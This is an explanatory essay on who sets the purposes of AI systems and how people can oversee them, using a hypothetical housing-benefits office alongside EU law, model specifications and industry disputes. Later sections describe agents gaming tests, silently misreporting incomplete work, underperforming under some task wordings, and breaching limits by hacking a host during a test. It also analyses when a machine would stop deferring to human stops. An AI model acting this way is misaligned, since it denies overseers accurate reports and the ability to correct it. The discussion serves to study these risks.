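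Even together, these remedies might not remove the causes of such failures. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The Dutch repayment rule was a structural failure, since the officials who enforced it were applying the law as the courts then understood it.

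### If the office pays, why keep the reviewer?

If the organisation is liable for every wrong decision, a separate duty to employ reviewers can look unnecessary. To avoid paying compensation, the organisation will look for the cheapest way to prevent errors, which might be human review or more up-to-date income data. A law requiring reviewers could force it to spend money on people who catch few errors, when the same money would have prevented more wrong refusals elsewhere. The claimant would also know to sue the organisation, so there would be no need for a clerk to blame.

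The objection is right about reviewers who are there only to take the blame. The office should drop that role, and claimants would lose nothing. But liability takes effect after the harm, while a reviewer can stop a refusal before the rent is due, and money paid years later does not give the man back his home. Liability also depends on somebody discovering the mistake, and a caseworker who reads files may find one that the claimant never would. Australia's front-line staff noticed that something was wrong years before the courts did. They needed managers who had to listen to them, and liability gives managers a reason to do so.

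Moving most of the liability to the organisation could improve review, because caseworkers who do not fear being held liable for the system's failures have less reason to hide them. They would still be responsible for reading the file honestly and reporting what they find. The case for keeping human reviewers is weakest where money fully repairs the harm. If a system wrongly delays a €20 refund, the organisation can pay it with interest, and requiring it to employ reviewers would add little.

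## Why should people set the purposes of AI, and which people?

Appeals and compensation deal with decisions that break the rules. They do little for a claimant whom the benefits office correctly refuses under rules that serve a purpose nobody should have chosen, such as rationing support to fit an old budget. To help that claimant, people have to control the purpose. The arguments for this control are based on the speed of machines, what computers may lack, and democracy, but they don't settle which people should choose the purpose.

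### Wiener's bottle factory

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous simply because it was fast. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that they might do so only after it had finished its task. For example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output could go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

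A stop button would not have saved the owner, who didn't know it was time to press it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls because the body sends no information about its position. He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also described a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points and destroy the country.

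A system's purpose matters more when the system is harder to stop. If the benefits office holds refusal letters for a week, a supervisor may notice a badly chosen purpose before it harms anyone. If letters go out at once and managers read only monthly figures, about 3,000 households could receive refusals before they notice the problem.

But Wiener's argument shows only that the purpose has to be right, not that people have to choose it. If a machine could work out what people want more accurately than they could write it down, the argument would support using the machine's version.

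### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, gave a reason for keeping the choice with people. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he separated deciding, a calculation that people can program, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion. He thought AI might well be possible, but that people should never let computers make important decisions because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

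A benefits office is deciding when it works out whether a claimant's income is below the limit. Choosing comes earlier, when someone settles how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payment. If the office treats a wrong refusal as three times as bad, software can use that ratio to calculate which claims to review, but the ratio itself comes from a person's judgment.

The claim about what computers will always lack is the weak part of the argument. A current language model can read a letter about hardship and respond to the distress in it, and the claimant gets the same money whether or not the model feels any compassion. The distinction is easier to defend as a claim about who should make the choice than about who is able to make it.

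People can also fail to choose a purpose. Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retell Weizenbaum's story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think moral objections were enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. The scientists could have questioned the purpose of the bombing, but they offered a different means instead.

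### A say in the rules people live under

People who live under a purpose should have a say in it, just as they should in the law. This argument from self-government would apply even if machines chose good purposes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the argument in a post that appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and that the same reasoning rules out government by AI.

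Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the rival company OpenAI, worries in *These Parchment Barriers* that a government might no longer need to bargain with its people if autonomous weapons, automated offices and the output of data centres replaced soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Rulers have always needed these groups, who could withhold their cooperation. Robodebt suggests that this check was never very strong, since managers ignored the objections of front-line staff, but an office with no staff would have nobody to object at all.

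Self-government does not require a vote on every purpose an AI is given. When someone uses software to sort their own photographs, nobody else needs a say in how it sorts them. The argument for giving others a say gets stronger as more people have to live with the result and fewer of them can avoid it.

### Principle 16 and the uncertain machine

In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles. Principle 16 is that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. The principle does not cover how people should express those objectives to a machine.

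Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks people should not try to write down an AI's purpose as a fixed objective, because they will always leave something out. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, stay uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, since they may have information it lacks.

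Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to someone and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it just acts, the average result is +2. If it first lets the person stop it, and the person knows which case applies, the bad outcomes become zero and the average rises to +6. In general, where *U* is the unknown value of the action and E means the average:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

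The left side is the value of letting an informed person decide, and the right side is the value of the machine's best choice on its own. The two are equal when the machine has no uncertainty about whether the action is good.

This assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the machine calculates a 99% chance that the action is good, and the person judges wrongly one time in five. Acting is then worth 9.8 on average and deferring only 7.9. A machine designed only to get the best result would stop deferring, for the same reason that fallible reviewers make an accurate benefits system worse. Russell's proposal therefore keeps people in control only as long as the information they provide improves the result more than their errors worsen it. It also needs a way to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

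### Could a wiser system choose better?

People often choose bad purposes. People, not machines, devised Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule for repaying childcare benefit. A system with more information and no need to win elections might have chosen better.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, describes a stronger form of this view. According to this argument, if AI has proven better than people at medicine and disaster prevention, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

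Crash rates can show which driver is better because almost everyone shares the goal of getting passengers there alive. No similar measure can show whether a city should spend its money on housing or on clinics. If there are objective moral truths, that question may still have a right answer, and a wiser system might find it. But people would need some way to tell that the system had found the right answer before giving it the power to act on it.

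Human control is not enough to make a purpose good either. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises a lecture in which Ball argued that people should keep their primacy because they built civilisation. It agrees that human primacy is worth defending, but objects that Ball gave virtue and value no role in the society he wanted. This is a fair criticism of the lecture's argument, but people can act on their conclusions about what is good only if they still control purposes.

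Another objection is that people can choose to hand a decision over to AI. If a parliament votes, after open debate, to let an AI system set housing policy, the first half of Principle 16 seems to allow it.

People may also hand over control without deciding to. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views rather than OpenAI's, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to stop intervening. Once this happens across the economy, markets may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball accepts that people might still benefit greatly if the machines valued people highly.

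### Delegation that can be withdrawn

Even someone who trusts an AI system to choose good purposes should usually want the power to take the choice back. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the purposes it chooses improve life by one unit a year, and a 10% chance that they make life worse by five units a year. Over 50 years, delegating the choice permanently yields an average gain of 20 units. If parliament can end a bad arrangement after two years, the average gain is 44 units.

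Voters might also dismiss a good system. If they did so half the time, again after two years, the average would fall to 22.4, still slightly better than permanent delegation. Permanent delegation does better only if voters dismiss good systems more than about 56% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement over how bad a wrong purpose could be and how badly people would use the power to withdraw.

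In an essay translated into Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein imagines that Americans can press a button that makes China far more powerful than the United States. In return, they would get new medicines, cheap energy and lives of luxury, but they could never regain control. Klein thinks the AI industry's hopes for the future amount to a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

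John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A generation that permanently gave up control over the purposes of AI would go further, because it would also bind people not yet born.

A legal right to withdraw is not enough. The benefits office could cancel its software contract tomorrow, but its three caseworkers could not process 10,000 claims a month. To take a decision back in practice, people must be able to see that something is wrong, and they need staff or another system to take over, enough money for the change, and a current system that does not resist being replaced. An office can lose these one at a time through sensible savings, even while its contract still allows it to cancel.

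### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. A coalition wrote the declaration's 33 principles in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to Hardin's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

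The declaration repeats the first half of Asilomar's Principle 16 word for word, but leaves out the part about human-chosen objectives. Its other principles partly make up for the omission. The signatories want decisions about AI's role in work and civic life to have democratic support, and powerful systems to have an off-switch. They would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. They also oppose any AI development that irreversibly limits people's agency over their future, which comes close to banning delegation that people cannot withdraw.

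A poll suggests that these ideas are popular. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 77% of 1,004 likely US voters wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate, while 11% preferred to give it more independence. The institute campaigns for the declaration. The question offered only speed and scale as benefits of more independence, so the poll doesn't show how many people would still choose human control if it delayed, say, a cure for cancer.

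### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that many people at Anthropic took a different view. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills did not estimate how many employees think so. Mills also mentioned a company slide from several years ago about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and a February interview in which Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to hand decisions to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

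Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. OpenAI states in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and it proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

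Amodei answered Mills the same day and called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks is often desirable, but he would consider limits where it causes severe job losses or where AI builds the next generation of AI. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Axios stood by its original report.

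The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful because somebody else has normally set the task's purpose. The passenger in a self-driving car, for example, chooses the destination. The distinction works less well for tasks that involve setting purposes along the way. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their judgment of what makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Distributing resources is a task, but deciding what to reward also influences what a society values. Processing housing claims from start to finish can raise the same problem if the system has to decide what counts as hardship.

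Amodei did not say how to tell when delegated tasks have together become government, and neither did Wang or Altman in the remarks that started the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. His view is pessimistic, but it fits the public statements, which contain much more agreement about keeping people in control than detail about how to do it.

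### Which people?

The statement "Humanity must remain in control" does not identify a person or group that can make decisions. Bannon and Rice can both sign it and still want very different things from a benefits system.

Several groups could set the purposes of the benefits office's software. If the software uses a language model, the model's developer has already shaped the model's behaviour, partly through written rules. Developers know the technology best and can change it fastest, but nobody elected them, and they have products to sell. The office is the developer's customer and knows the work, but if its budget is tight, it may prefer a system that refuses too many people. Users know their own needs, but they can have purposes that hurt others. For example, the man's landlord might use the same model to look for a way to evict him.

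Elected governments have the best claim to set purposes that bind everyone, because voters can remove them. But Robodebt was an elected government's project, and its victims were a minority with little influence. The people affected have the most at stake, but they disagree with one another. Current claimants may want quick payments, taxpayers may want stricter checks, and some future claimants don't yet know that the system will affect them.

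Amodei argues that society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each make some of these choices. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whose choice prevails when they conflict. One reasonable test is whether people can avoid the result. Someone who dislikes how a chatbot writes can use another one, so users and developers can decide that themselves. The man cannot apply to a different benefits office, so its purpose needs a public decision.

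The test is harder to apply to the few companies that make the leading models. Their customers can in theory leave, but leaving changes little if the companies make similar choices. Those choices also affect people who never use the models themselves but deal with employers, banks and public offices that do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave.

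### Asking a thousand people

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried asking the public.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | Ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| Match with the company's own rules | About half of the concepts and values overlapped | About 80% agreement |
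| What changed | Researchers trained a separate model on the public's rules | The company made some changes to its rules |

The two measures of agreement are too different to compare.

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable suggestions, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second group likely to agree.

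This scoring protects minorities. Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters. If 90% of each group likes a statement, it scores 0.81. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one like a statement, its overall support is also about 90%, but it scores only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would pass. Two real statements failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

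The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability, which the public's rules emphasised. The models did equally well on language and maths, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. With either set of rules, the model reflected the views of liberals better than those of conservatives. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its rules.

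OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the company's written rules to rank the same answers that the participants had ranked. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that the company adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

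The public's involvement was weak when judged by knowledge, time and authority, as a caseworker's review would be. Anthropic's participants cast about 34 votes each, and people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI could not take part. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its internal reviewers decided which changes to make. OpenAI was also less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy, so people had the least influence over the most important rules.

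OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of public input as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. For now, it is closer to market research than to public control. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks about politics, but nobody asked them whether the company should build more capable models, or for what purpose. To give the public authority, a company could commit in advance to adopt every rule that passes an agreed threshold, or a legislature could require it to. Anthropic's researchers did train a model on the rules that passed, but the participants could not make the company release it.

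## How is a purpose written into an AI system, and how is it lost?

People can agree on a good purpose and still end up with a system that serves a different one. Software needs a target it can measure, and somebody may narrow the purpose at each step between the law and the running program. Developers and users give general-purpose models a purpose in ordinary language, but the models don't always follow it.

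### From "pay those entitled" to "flag likely overpayments"

Suppose parliament tells the benefits office to pay the right amount of housing support to everyone who is entitled to it. The purpose could change like this on its way into the software:

| Step | Who takes it | What the purpose becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Parliament | Pay those entitled, in the right amount |
| Written specification | The office's managers | Reduce incorrect payments |
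| Measurable target | The contractor's engineers | Predict which payments are too high |
| Trained system | The engineers, using past cases | Find claims that resemble confirmed overpayments |
| Use | Supervisors and caseworkers | Work through the flagged claims and recover the money |

Each step is easy to defend. The managers need a specification that they can hold a contractor to. The engineers choose overpayments because the office has records of them. The office sends a debt notice when it discovers an overpayment, but an underpaid tenant may never find out, so there is no record to learn from.

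The resulting system looks only for overpayments. Suppose the 10,000 monthly claims contain 900 errors: 400 overpayments, 350 underpayments and 150 wrong refusals. A perfect overpayment detector would find all 400 overpayments and miss the other 500 errors, each of which would leave a claimant with too little money. The reported monthly detection rate would still be 100%, and caseworkers who checked the flagged claims would confirm that every one was an overpayment.

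Training can narrow the purpose again, because the office has confirmed overpayments only among claims that somebody investigated. If investigators spent ten years checking mostly self-employed people, the software will learn to rate self-employed people as risky and send caseworkers back to them. The overpayments those caseworkers find then become training data for the next version.

The managers could instead ask for software that predicts underpayments as well as overpayments, and use random samples of refusals and payments to supply the missing records. But finding underpayments costs the office money, while finding overpayments brings money in, so a manager with a tight budget has a reason to keep software that predicts only overpayments.

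### Health costs in place of health needs

A well-known example of a bad proxy comes from hospitals in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because sick people usually cost more and insurers already record what they pay.

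The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to it. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised Black patients' share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

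The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have passed it. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers and the software's developer tried a target that combined health with cost, instead of cost alone, the measured bias fell by 84%.

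A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. Somebody who can't afford to see a doctor will look healthy. No test of predictive accuracy reveals this kind of fault, so someone has to compare the target with the programme's purpose.

### Stated purposes in EU law

The AI Act ties many of a provider's duties to the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The provider sets out this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk and which risks the provider must test for. Because sales material counts, a company can't describe its product as an office aid in the manual while advertising it for ranking claimants.

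But an intended purpose is a use, and the Act's preamble accepts that it can differ from the objectives the software optimises. The contractor could therefore truthfully describe its product as "software for assessing housing claims" even though the software searches only for overpayments. Providers of high-risk systems must also declare their systems' accuracy. This would expose the problem if the contractor had to report missed underpayments, but not if it reported only how many overpayments the software found.

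The GDPR restricts how personal data is used rather than which systems are built. Its rule of purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars them from later using it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The man who lost his job in March sent the office his dismissal letter so that it could decide his claim. The office could probably use the letter to check how fast it answers its post, but it could not sell the letter to a lender. Whether it could train a fraud detector on the letter is harder to decide, and depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what the man could expect when he sent the letter, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect him and what safeguards the office has.

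Purpose limitation would not have prevented the mistake with health costs, because using medical bills to choose patients for extra care is a legitimate purpose. The mistake was in what the software predicted from the bills.

### Must people define an AI system's objectives?

US law is written on the assumption that humans set an AI system's objectives. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress took this almost word for word from a 2019 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

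In November 2023 the OECD changed "human-defined objectives" to "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition of an AI system. Its explanatory memorandum justifies the change on the grounds that a developer may program an objective directly, but an objective can also be implicit in the rules people write or the data a system learns from, and some systems can learn new objectives. A language model, for example, acquires much of its behaviour by imitating human text and learning from people's ratings of its answers. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's newer wording.

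The OECD was describing how AI works, and it did not give up the principle that people should decide what AI is for. Its wording is more accurate. The engineers gave the benefits system an explicit objective, to flag overpayments, but it also learned an implicit one from the old files that nobody had defined, to flag the kinds of people investigators used to suspect. On a strict reading of the US definition, a company might argue that a system with objectives nobody defined is not AI, which would exempt the systems that most need attention. A court would probably reject that argument, since people still define some objective for every system they train.

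### Models with no single purpose

The legal tools work best when a provider builds a system for one job. A general-purpose model can draft a refusal letter or plan a holiday, and its developers can't list every use in advance. They also can't easily give a specific purpose for the personal data in the training text, because they collect the text before anyone knows what the model will do.

The AI Act can't classify general-purpose models by use, so it classifies them by capability and the computation used to train them. Providers of these models have separate duties, such as documenting them and giving information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

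The intended purpose is set later, when someone builds a product on the model. If the benefits office uses a general chatbot to decide housing claims, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. It then has to answer for risks in a model that it did not train and would know little about, while the model's developer would know little about the purpose. The chatbot's original provider must normally help with information, but can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

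### Article 88bis

The Council of the EU wants to make it easier to use personal data for AI. Under the GDPR, one legal basis for using someone's data is a "legitimate interest". An organisation that relies on it must define its interest, show that it needs the data to serve that interest, and show that the person's rights do not outweigh it. The position that member states agreed in October 2026 includes a new Article 88bis, which would confirm that companies can use this basis to develop and operate AI without needing consent.

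European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* recounts that, during the negotiations, the Council's presidency moved the clause into a recital in May and the next presidency, held by Ireland, restored it to the main text in September. Supporters of reform had a reason to want it in the main text, because recitals do not bind as a law's articles do, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out in criticising the weaker version.

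The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb objects to the new Article 88bis. The group argues that the GDPR now allows data processing for defined purposes, such as keeping tax records or preventing fraud, while the new article would allow it whenever AI is involved. Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, says in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that something illegal in an Excel spreadsheet would become legal with an AI agent. According to noyb's *AI*, the article would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats they wrote decades ago.

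Defenders of the clause can reply that it changes little. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, had already accepted in 2024 that a legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI development, if the organisation passes the test in each case. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that AI companies often rely on this basis today, although lawyers dispute it, and that the new rule would keep the balancing test. People could object to the use of their data for AI whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data, such as health records, would be allowed in training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas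 Byrne, defended the whole package because he expects it to reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation.

As these sources describe the text, a company would still have to show that it needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh its interest, so noyb exaggerates when it says that companies could do "basically anything" with personal data. European Law Blog objects more narrowly that a company can't weigh an interest it has not defined, and that "developing AI" covers too many activities to count as a defined interest. This objection is harder to answer. The Commission's original version would have settled in advance that the interest was legitimate. The Council's shorter text reduces this problem but does not solve it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* similarly warned that the rule in an earlier draft could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

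Suppose a company that screens tenants for landlords has ten years of tenants' messages. Today it must state a precise purpose for using them, such as detecting forged payslips. On a generous reading of Article 88bis, it could begin by saying that it is developing an AI model. That description would also fit a model that predicts which tenants will complain about damp, but the balance between the company's interest and the tenants' rights is very different in the two cases.

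The benefits office itself would gain little from the clause, because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

### Written instructions for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model gets much of its purpose from instructions, and somebody has to decide whose instructions count. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. Both companies publish these documents and also use them in training.

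OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the document as a guide for situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly cover. Its foundation is "faithfulness to human intent", one of the new version's five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within whatever limits OpenAI and the developers have set. If the benefits office built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the office would be the developer and the man would be the user. He could ask the chatbot to explain a form in simpler language, but he could not tell it to approve his claim.

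A faithful model should work out what people want and value rather than obey them literally, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. In OpenAI's example, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that the person once asked for predictable hours, but it must make that assumption visible and let the person correct it. This protects well against losing a purpose, because the person can see a misunderstanding before acting on it.

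OpenAI also restricts which goals its models may have. Its mission is to benefit humanity, but before revising its *Model Spec* it explained that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. An earlier version of the *Model Spec* (2025) barred models from adopting extra goals, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or enforcing morality. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

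Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (businesses that build on Claude), then to users. This order is not strict, since users have some protections that operators can't remove. During the current stage of AI development, Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values. It must never help with certain things, including weapons of mass destruction and attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate power.

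Outside those fixed limits, Claude may refuse a request as a "conscientious objector", even if it comes from Anthropic. But it must refuse openly and may not use lies, sabotage or resistance to correction to get its way. The constitution also considers it dishonest for Claude to deliberately weaken an answer and present it as its best work. These rules are important because a model that relies on its own ethical judgement will sometimes disagree with the people it works for.

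Written principles leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Model Spec is that many of its added examples are cases with obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult ones. Suppose the office tells an AI agent to list overpayments, and the agent notices hundreds of tenants who receive too little. If the agent follows the instruction literally, it ignores parliament's purpose, but if it replaces the instruction with that purpose, it decides for the office what the agent's job is. The best response is probably to produce the list and tell the office about the underpayments.

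### When models depart from their task

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. AI systems depart from their tasks in several ways, some much easier to notice than others.

Some agents cheat by satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. This is the proxy problem again, except that the agent finds the gap between the measure and the purpose by itself. In the benefits office, an agent with a target of clearing the backlog could close every claim that lacks a payslip. That would clear the backlog, but some of those tenants would lose support they were entitled to.

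An agent can also pursue its assigned goal but break the limits on how it may reach it. CNA mentions an OpenAI agent that, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When an AI agent refuses a task openly, people can still decide what to do next. If the agent tells the benefits office that it won't list overpayments because recovering them would make tenants homeless, the manager knows there is no list and can argue, change the instruction or give the job to a caseworker. If the agent instead silently omits 150 tenants to spare them and hands over the other 250 names as a complete list, the manager loses that chance. The manager might also want to spare those tenants, but nobody with authority chose to let their debts go, and nobody at the office knows that the agent did.

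Weaker work is even harder to spot than missing names. Suppose an agent assesses 80% of claims correctly when the office describes the job as paying arrears, but only 70% when the office calls it debt recovery. A manager who saw only the 70% figure would probably think the claims were difficult.

The office could test for such a gap by giving the agent equivalent batches of claims under the two descriptions. It would need roughly 300 claims in each batch to have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and it would have to guess beforehand which descriptions might make the agent's work worse.

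## Can people oversee AI that works faster than they do or knows more?

People can oversee faster or more knowledgeable AI in some kinds of work, but rarely by reading and approving everything it does. The AI can act before anyone looks, or take more actions than people can read. Even a reviewer who reads everything in time may not know enough to tell whether the work is right. Adding reviewers would help with the volume, and slowing the system would give them more time, but neither would help them judge work they don't understand.

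AI agents make all three difficulties worse. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without instruction at each step. Suppose the benefits office replaces its housing system with agents that read claimants' letters, email employers, correct records and pay or close claims. Caseworkers used to review one decision per claim. If an agent takes 40 actions on each claim, 10,000 claims a month produce 400,000 actions. An email to the wrong employer can do harm even if the final decision is right.

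### Speed

Suppose a faulty update makes the agents close valid claims at a rate of 20 a minute. They could close a whole month's claims in little more than eight hours. How many they close before the office stops them depends on three delays:

| Delay | Time | Claims wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fault | 1 hour | 1,200 |
| The supervisor decides to stop the agents | 10 minutes | 200 |
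| The agents stop | 35 seconds | 12 |

The last row uses a figure from OpenAI, which announced in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A fast stop is useful, but in this example over 99% of the damage happens before anyone gives the order. A halt also can't recall an email or cancel a payment that has already gone through.

The office would do better to delay the effect of each closure. With a 24-hour delay, the supervisor could cancel all 1,412 closures before any tenant lost money. A delay works only when nobody needs the action immediately.

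Defence against cyberattacks often can't wait. In November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, but by February was doubling every five months or less. If a defender has to find a manager before cutting off an intruder, the intruder gains that time. People can still decide in advance what the defensive software may shut down by itself, and review what it did afterwards.

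### Human control of weapons

Armies face the same problem with higher stakes. The Straits Times reports that AI has shortened "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, from hours to minutes or even seconds. Keeping the final decision with a person doesn't solve this if the system also proposes far more targets, because an officer who received 200 proposals in an hour would have 18 seconds for each.

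A US Defense Department directive, as revised in 2023, says that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. That level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A ship's defences may shoot down a salvo of missiles automatically under an operator's supervision, because nobody could approve each shot in time. Most other weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. In those cases, people exercise much of their judgement before the battle, when they design and test the weapon and give orders.

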